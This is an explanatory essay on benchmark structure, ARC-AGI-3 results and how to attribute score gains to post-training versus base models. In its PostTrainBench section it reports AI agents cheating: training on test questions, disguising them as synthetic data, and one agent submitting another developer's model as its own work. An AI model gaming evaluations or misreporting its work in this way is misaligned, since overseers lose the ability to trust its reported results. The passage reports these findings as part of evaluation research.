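To judge which components are more than noise, Epoch AI compared them with components from random tables of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks have the largest weights in the second component:

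| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very advanced mathematics | −0.26 |

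A model with a high value on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general ability would suggest. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. The bottom five include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects who made a model more than how capable it is.

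Many models in the database have scores for only some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. This may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

Other analyses have found a larger first component. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found that it explained 79.4% of the variance across 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks of a leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The two results are not independent, because both papers took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's figure is probably lower because it used a more varied set of tests.

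Researchers agree less about factors beyond the general component. The earlier studies that Zhu reviews found between one and eight factors, depending on the models, the tests and the rule for keeping factors. Zhu also checked how much the smaller factors help predict scores on four tests of paid professional or agentic work. With the best-fitting statistical method, a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in those scores, and three factors explained 81%. With some other methods, the three factors had no advantage over the average.

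### A shared ability or many separate investments

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on every domain at once.

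The same table of scores can have different causes. In the example above, C and D might be 40 points ahead of their predecessors on both tests because their developers found a way to improve reasoning in general, or because each developer bought mathematics and coding data in the same year.

Adjusting for release date doesn't settle where the general factor comes from. Zhu found that release date explains about half of the variation in the factor. Adjusting every score for date lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample is too small to be confident that the share fell at all. The adjustment would remove the effects of both steady progress in one shared ability and separate purchases made each year. The remaining common variance could still come from richer developers doing more of everything.

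Whether benchmarks measure one shared ability or several separate ones doesn't show which stage of training produced them. A shared ability could come from pretraining on varied text, or from reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length and check its work in any subject. Separate abilities could come from different parts of the pretraining data as easily as from different rewards. So a large general component isn't evidence that post-training adds little.

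An experiment that improved training in one domain and then measured the others would be more informative. The work on benchmark-targeted data did something similar with small base models, and text that suited one test often lowered scores on another. This looks like the contingent world, though the amount of training was fixed, so adding text for one test meant removing text for others. A developer with a larger budget could add new data without removing any.

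Epoch AI proposes that outsiders could find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and test whether scores on it follow general capability. But nobody outside a company knows what is unusual for its models, because the training data is secret. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

For now, the second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending also supports this view. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) reports that leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, in which models practise tasks and earn rewards, and that their followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep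 discount. Lambert thinks the Chinese companies can keep up on any test that such an environment can imitate. But as Epoch AI points out, buying specialised environments would also make sense if practice in one of them transferred well to other tasks.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Progress has also been uneven across types of task. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

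One explanation is the rewards used in post-training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks requires tasks that a program can grade, so developers can give a model far more practice at mathematics and code than at choosing a worthwhile research question.

But natural data may also be richer in the domains that are easy to check. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes AI's success in coding to the data rather than to how well structured the problems are. GitHub has 28 million public repositories, and programmers add more than a billion saved changes to them a year. These changes show how code got from a faulty version to a working one. Scientific papers, by contrast, mostly report final results and leave out failed experiments and arguments between colleagues.

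The rejected research papers fit both explanations, because research is hard to mark and its process is poorly recorded. Tasks that are plentiful in natural text but hard to mark are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations. According to the same essay, early language models could write advertisements and summarise news articles, which have no automatic check, but failed at coding and basic reasoning. Coding improved quickly once developers trained models specifically on code, beginning with systems such as OpenAI's Codex in 2021, well before they used reinforcement learning with automatic checks on a large scale. So natural data explains a good part of the early pattern of scores. It explains the recent gap less well, because the supply of human writing has changed much less than the amount of reinforcement learning.

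Some of the gap may come from how people measure progress. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify, grade and optimise for. Open-ended work often gets a yes-or-no verdict, such as a reviewer's rejection, which hides partial progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models spanning three years on the same research-reproduction task and found steady improvement in what had looked like a sudden new capability. Models are evidently improving at some tasks that are hard to check, even if they improve faster at tasks that are easy to check.

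### ARC-AGI-3, a test built to be unfamiliar

Another way to separate the two explanations is to use a task that is easy to check but rare in natural text. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells without instructions or a stated goal, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, the designers limited the value of earlier exposure by leaving out words, numbers and familiar symbols and by avoiding resemblance to existing games. They also published only 25 games and kept private 110 harder ones with mostly different mechanics.

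The score rewards learning quickly. For each level a model completes, it is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

People can solve all of the games, but no leading model scored above 0.5% at release. These are some of the scores since then on private games:

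| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% figure is from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, both from November.

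*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports the model's scores in two setups at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down after each move. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. At the lowest level of effort, with no extended reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one. Both setups used the same weights, so neither pretraining nor post-training can explain the difference.

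Training may still explain why the setup matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that its models are trained to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which the standard setup discards. ARC Prize defends the standard setup on the grounds that it is the same for every developer, and now reports scores from both setups.

The setup can't account for the whole rise, though. When OpenAI preserved GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in July, its score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the private games with a similar setup. Most of that difference must come from how OpenAI trained the newer model.

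That training may partly have taught the model to use, without being told, a method that older models could already follow. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with no change to its weights. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra taking a similar approach, inventing its own compact notation for a game's rules and state. However, the public games were already online when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that the model may have seen them in training.

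Results from the ARC Prize 2026 competition are less open to that objection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, without training any weights on the test games. But the system was built for these puzzles, so its score shows what a model can do with a lot of human help, not how it handles an unfamiliar task alone.

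New human writing can't explain a rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. The rise might come from better pretraining on existing text, from synthetic games, or from more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

How to interpret the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores depends on whether developers prepared for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate many similar games and train on them, and suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions, which used static puzzles. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt had not given the code or named the test. If developers also trained on imitation games for ARC-AGI-3, the rise shows how fast they can cover a new domain once they notice it. If they did not,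 skills from other training must have transferred to the games, as we would expect in the deep world.

The scores of other models suggest that any such transfer has limits. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 78% and 84% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4%, 2.6% and 5.8%, respectively, on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Differences in setup may explain some of the spread on ARC-AGI-3, and the scoring exaggerates small differences in ability. ARC Prize notes that leading models tend either to grasp a game and play it about as efficiently as people, or not to grasp it at all.

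People had written almost nothing about these games, but a program can tell exactly when a player has won, and models went from almost no points to a perfect score in eight months. However developers achieved this, it is evidence against the idea that rich natural data fully explains uneven progress.

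## What does a benchmark score say about how a model was post-trained?

Developers often change how they post-train a model, see the new model score higher, and credit the new method. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the first prominent public use of "post-training" to OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4, when the company credited the process with better results on measures of factuality.

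Crediting the post-training method for a higher score is reasonable if the old and new models were built on the same base model. Successive releases often use different base models, and then there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between the base model and post-training.

### Dividing the credit for a higher score

Suppose a developer has two base models and two post-training recipes, and tests every combination:

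| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 50 | 60 |
| Base B | 70 | 90 |

The old product used base A with recipe 1 and scored 50. The new one uses base B with recipe 2 and scores 90. If we change the recipe first, the score rises to 60, and the new base then takes it to 90, so we credit 10 points to the recipe and 30 to the base. It is equally correct to change the base first, but then the score rises to 70 before the new recipe takes it to 90, so we credit 20 points to each.

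The two estimates differ because recipe 2 adds 10 points to base A but 20 to base B. The extra 10 points come from the combination. Splitting them evenly would credit the recipe with 15 points and the base with 25, but that split is only a convention. If base B had scored 80 with recipe 2, the recipe would have added 10 points in either order. An outsider who sees only the 50 and the 90 can't tell whether the order matters.

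*How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write instructions for practical tasks, applied the same fine-tuning and then the same reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. Fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points to each copy's score. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a copy from a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the finished base model, so the gain from this reinforcement learning depended on the base model it started from.

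A higher base score may not last, either. *Puro-2B* (2026) compares two versions of a small model with the same architecture and training corpus, but different data orders and methods of producing the final weights. One version scored higher before post-training, but after giving both the same fine-tuning, the researchers concluded that this advantage may be temporary.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) tests the extreme case by taking models with random weights and no pretraining, and fine-tuning them heavily on competition mathematics and programming. These models trailed fully pretrained ones by only 8% to 20%, and did much better than base models without fine-tuning. A model with random weights has no useful abilities to elicit, so the abilities these models showed must have come from the fine-tuning.

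That is strong evidence against the claim that post-training can only bring out what a model learned in pretraining. But fine-tuning on this scale gives a model much of what it would normally get from pretraining, and the tests required a strict answer format, which put the untuned base models at a disadvantage. Pretraining also still mattered, since a short phase of it without specialised data closed between 25% and 84% of the gap for most of the models.

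### Comparisons that isolate post-training

The simplest way to isolate the effect of post-training is to keep the base model the same and change only the recipe. Outsiders can rarely do this with leading models, because companies seldom release the base versions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore uses open models to test whether post-training makes models invent more references. It covers three model families, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family includes the base model and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Comparing each version with the previous one shows what that stage added.

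Even models that share a base can't be compared fairly if the test favours one of them. Because a two-token cue can raise a base model's score so much, a comparison with a badly prompted base model can credit post-training with a gain that a better prompt could produce. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes one solution, in which base and post-trained models received the same prompt, with six worked examples, and the post-trained models were also tested in their usual chat format. The chat test is useful because a prompt that suits a base model may handicap a model trained for conversation.

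The gap between a base model's score and its post-trained version's score also depends on how many attempts each gets. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared the two versions using the same sampling settings, with the post-trained models' thinking mode turned off because it would have given them more computation per answer. With enough attempts the base models caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found, and the trend was the same with thinking turned on. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, since the models' developers don't fully disclose their recipes.

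### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls in a test of how well AI agents can post-train other models. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, one H100 chip and ten hours, and chooses its own data and methods. The test pairs each of four base models with up to 4 billion parameters (two from Qwen3, plus SmolLM3 and Gemma 3) with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 pairs. It also fixes the scoring prompts, so an agent has to change the model's weights to raise the model's score.

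These are the average scores across the four base models from March 2026, in percent. The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6. The official models are the developers' post-trained versions of the same base models.

| Benchmark | Base, standard test | Base, few-shot prompt | Best agent | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
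| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The standard test uses a chat format, which base models handle badly. On GPQA, they score far below the 25% expected from guessing. The few-shot prompt drops the chat format and includes some examples. This change alone raises the average by 10.6 points, about two-thirds of the best agent's gain from training.

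The agent's remaining advantage over the few-shot prompt comes entirely from function calling. With the benchmark's own weights, the agent leads by 5.1 points overall. BFCL, the function-calling test, contributes 5.5 points to the agent's side, so the few-shot prompt is 0.4 points ahead on the other six tests combined. A ranking that depends so much on one test is weak evidence of the broad post-training competence that Epoch AI says the overall score measures.

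Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Some later results fit this. *ANDES* (2026), which describes a tool that generates training data for a target benchmark, reports averages of 31.9% with SmolLM3-3B and 31.0% with Gemma-3-4B. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) tests a wider range of agents and methods on the same 28 pairs.

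The official models are a better guide to what large-scale post-training can add. They average 33 points more than their own bases do with a few-shot prompt, and pretraining can't explain the difference because each model shares its base's pretraining. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the bases could make up with many attempts.

A higher score also doesn't always mean better post-training overall. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Google was training a general assistant, whereas the agent only had to improve function calling. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) broadens the task by requiring a single model to do well on six benchmarks.

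Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions or copying them into supposedly synthetic data. A language model that audited the runs flagged 23 cases of such contamination among the newer agents, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Separately, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's official post-trained model as its own work. Rank and colleagues replace the score of any run they catch with the base model's score, but they acknowledge that the auditor can make mistakes. Anyone who saw only the original scores could have mistaken these runs for successful post-training.

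### Abilities that post-training weakens

Training for one purpose can make a model worse at others. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured this in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 80 billion parameters. They post-trained the models further on legal or medical material mixed with general data, then tested abilities that the training didn't target. The table shows some of the changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, as percentages of each starting value.

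| What the test measures | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

General knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and code. Performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4%. These losses may not show up on common benchmarks. For example, after legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher than before on MMLU-Pro and IFEval but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

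The method of post-training made a large difference. In a comparison with matched training conditions, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies where one is better than the other, lowered them by 2.7%. Applying DPO after fine-tuning also reduced Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%, so that loss can't have been permanent damage to an ability that only pretraining could supply.

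Not all of these changes are harmful. A lawyer may prefer shorter replies with fewer bullet points. Thede and colleagues also count it as a loss when a model more often declines requests that lack necessary information, although declining may be the right response. Because they started with post-trained models, their figures show the losses from adapting a finished model, not from turning a base model into an assistant.

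*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of models before and after post-training, including base models. It argues that an average score hides forgetting, because remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. It therefore counts how many answers go from right to wrong and how many go from wrong to right. If 12% of answers change in each direction, the score stays the same even though 24% of the answers have changed.

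Lucky guesses can also make answers change. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share that goes from right to wrong by chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

where a_before and a_after are the accuracies. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3%, which would reduce the 12% above to 9%. The correction may be too small. By their own reasoning, a model with 70% accuracy knows 60% of the answers and guesses the other 40%. If its knowledge doesn't change and it guesses afresh each time, 0.4 × ¼ × ¾, or 7.5%, of all answers will go from right to wrong.

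Training base models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low (under 10% of questions), but it was 10–20% for knowledge and above 20% for culture. In some of these cases, the model still had the knowledge but failed to show it. For example, a mathematics model sometimes replied with random text in several languages, and models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program. Larger models generally forgot less.

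### What different kinds of test reflect

Thede and colleagues divide their tests into those that measure what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. Post-training affects all three, but developers have the most direct control over the defaults.

Scores on knowledge tests depend heavily on pretraining, because a model can't recall a fact it never learned. Post-training also affects the score by changing whether the model answers in a usable form, and it can add facts, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed with recent news. If a score rises a lot after a short run of post-training, the model is more likely to have gotten better at using knowledge it already had, or to have been trained on leaked test questions, than to have learned many new facts.

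Tests of instruction following reflect post-training much more directly, since base models tend to continue a request rather than carry it out. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes popular benchmarks as reflecting how developers trained models at the time. Chat benchmarks came first, then tests of a wider range of skills, then hard reasoning problems, and now long tasks that involve using tools.

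How often a model refuses requests is mostly a policy choice by its developer. Two developers could start from the same base model and deliberately produce models that refuse very different shares of requests. A refusal rate is therefore little evidence of what a model knows, and a model that refuses often may still have dangerous knowledge.

One of the first famous results for post-training was based on human preference. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model can't plausibly have contained more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, but it was much better at doing what people asked. So the result is good evidence that post-training made a model more useful, but not that it added knowledge.

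Scores on long agent tasks are the hardest to interpret because they reflect the base model, practice in similar environments, and the software that connects the model to its tools. Exposure to the answers can also raise scores. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce original human-written bug fixes from that benchmark, a checked version of SWE-bench. The fixes are public, so the models could have seen them in pretraining.

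Even comparing a post-trained model with its own base model may not reveal that test items leaked into pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, find that post-training can revive the effect of such leaks. The base model's score might show little sign of the leak, so people would attribute the later gain to post-training.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

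Developers often present a better safety score as the result of safety training. *Safetywashing* (2024), an audit by the Center for AI Safety, tested whether such scores measure anything separate from general ability. It combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a capability score, then compared it with their safety benchmark results. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and training compute.

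Scores on tests of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed sets of attacks had a strong positive correlation with capability. The correlation was weaker for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. It was negative for sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and for the risk of helping with weapons.

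These are correlations across models, so they don't show that safety training has no effect on a particular model. Truthfulness, for example, rises with capability across models, but Chen and colleagues also raised it substantially by retraining only a base model's output layer. Comparing two post-training recipes on the same base model can separate the effect of post-training from that of capability, but comparing a company's new model with its old one can't.

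*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. In the studies it covers, safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvements in capability would predict. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure safety training, provided that the tests can detect it.

Some can't. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, which asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records the model catches. If a proportion π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

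F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was the best at recognising safe records, scored only 0.702. Post-training that made a model label every record unsafe could therefore raise its F1 score without improving its judgement. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give this program 0.5.

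### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

R-Judge's main score has a problem with construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people say it measures. A developer who claims that a post-training recipe improved "reasoning" or "safety" needs a valid test as well as a fair comparison.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements featured 231 benchmarks, 63.2% of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities, and sometimes a developer's own description changed between releases.

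Baack and colleagues then compared the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure. They found that popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning consist mostly of science and mathematics, and that many of the papers introducing them include little discussion of construct validity. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to post-train with automatic checks, so a developer could improve a model's mathematics and truthfully report a higher score on a test of "general reasoning".

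A second test of the same ability is a useful check. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) call agreement between such tests convergent validity, and they found cases where it was missing. For example, models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on HellaSwag's text-completion items on the same subject. If a post-training recipe helps on only one of these tests, it may have taught the model a question format. Diddee and colleagues also warn about poor coverage, such as programming tests with many more examples in Python than in Go.

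Training can change what a test measures. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) compares developers' use of benchmarks to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they do on other tasks. The comparison is fair for narrow training, but it doesn't show how much the gains from a particular training recipe carry over to other tasks. To find out, a developer has to use tests that played no part in the training. Giving every model the same practice before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, also helps to show whether one recipe's advantage is only familiarity with the task.

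### What a developer should report

For a score to count as evidence about post-training, a developer should report at least the following:

- **All the combinations it can afford.** The most informative are the old recipe on the new base and the new recipe on the old base. A company that keeps its base models secret can still publish their scores.
- **The base model's best score.** This means a serious attempt to find a good prompt for it, and results for one attempt and for many.
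- **The exact versions and settings.** *Frontier Lag* proposes a reporting standard, VERSIO-AI, that covers model versions and elicitation methods. The settings should include the prompt, sampling, thinking mode, tools and limits on length.
- **Repeated training runs.** Claude Opus 4.6's average of 75.9% on BFCL in PostTrainBench has a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so a single run could easily have made a recipe look much better or worse than it was.
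- **How the training data relates to the test.** Developers should say whether they used the benchmark's training questions or generated similar ones, and should search both the pretraining and the post-training data for copies and close rewordings.
- **What got worse.** This requires tests the recipe didn't target, and a count of the answers that went from right to wrong.

A developer who can do only one extra training run should apply the old recipe to the new base. In the example with bases A and B, that run would score 70, which would show that the new recipe adds 20 points to the model people will use. How to divide the full 40-point rise between the base and the recipe would still be open to dispute.
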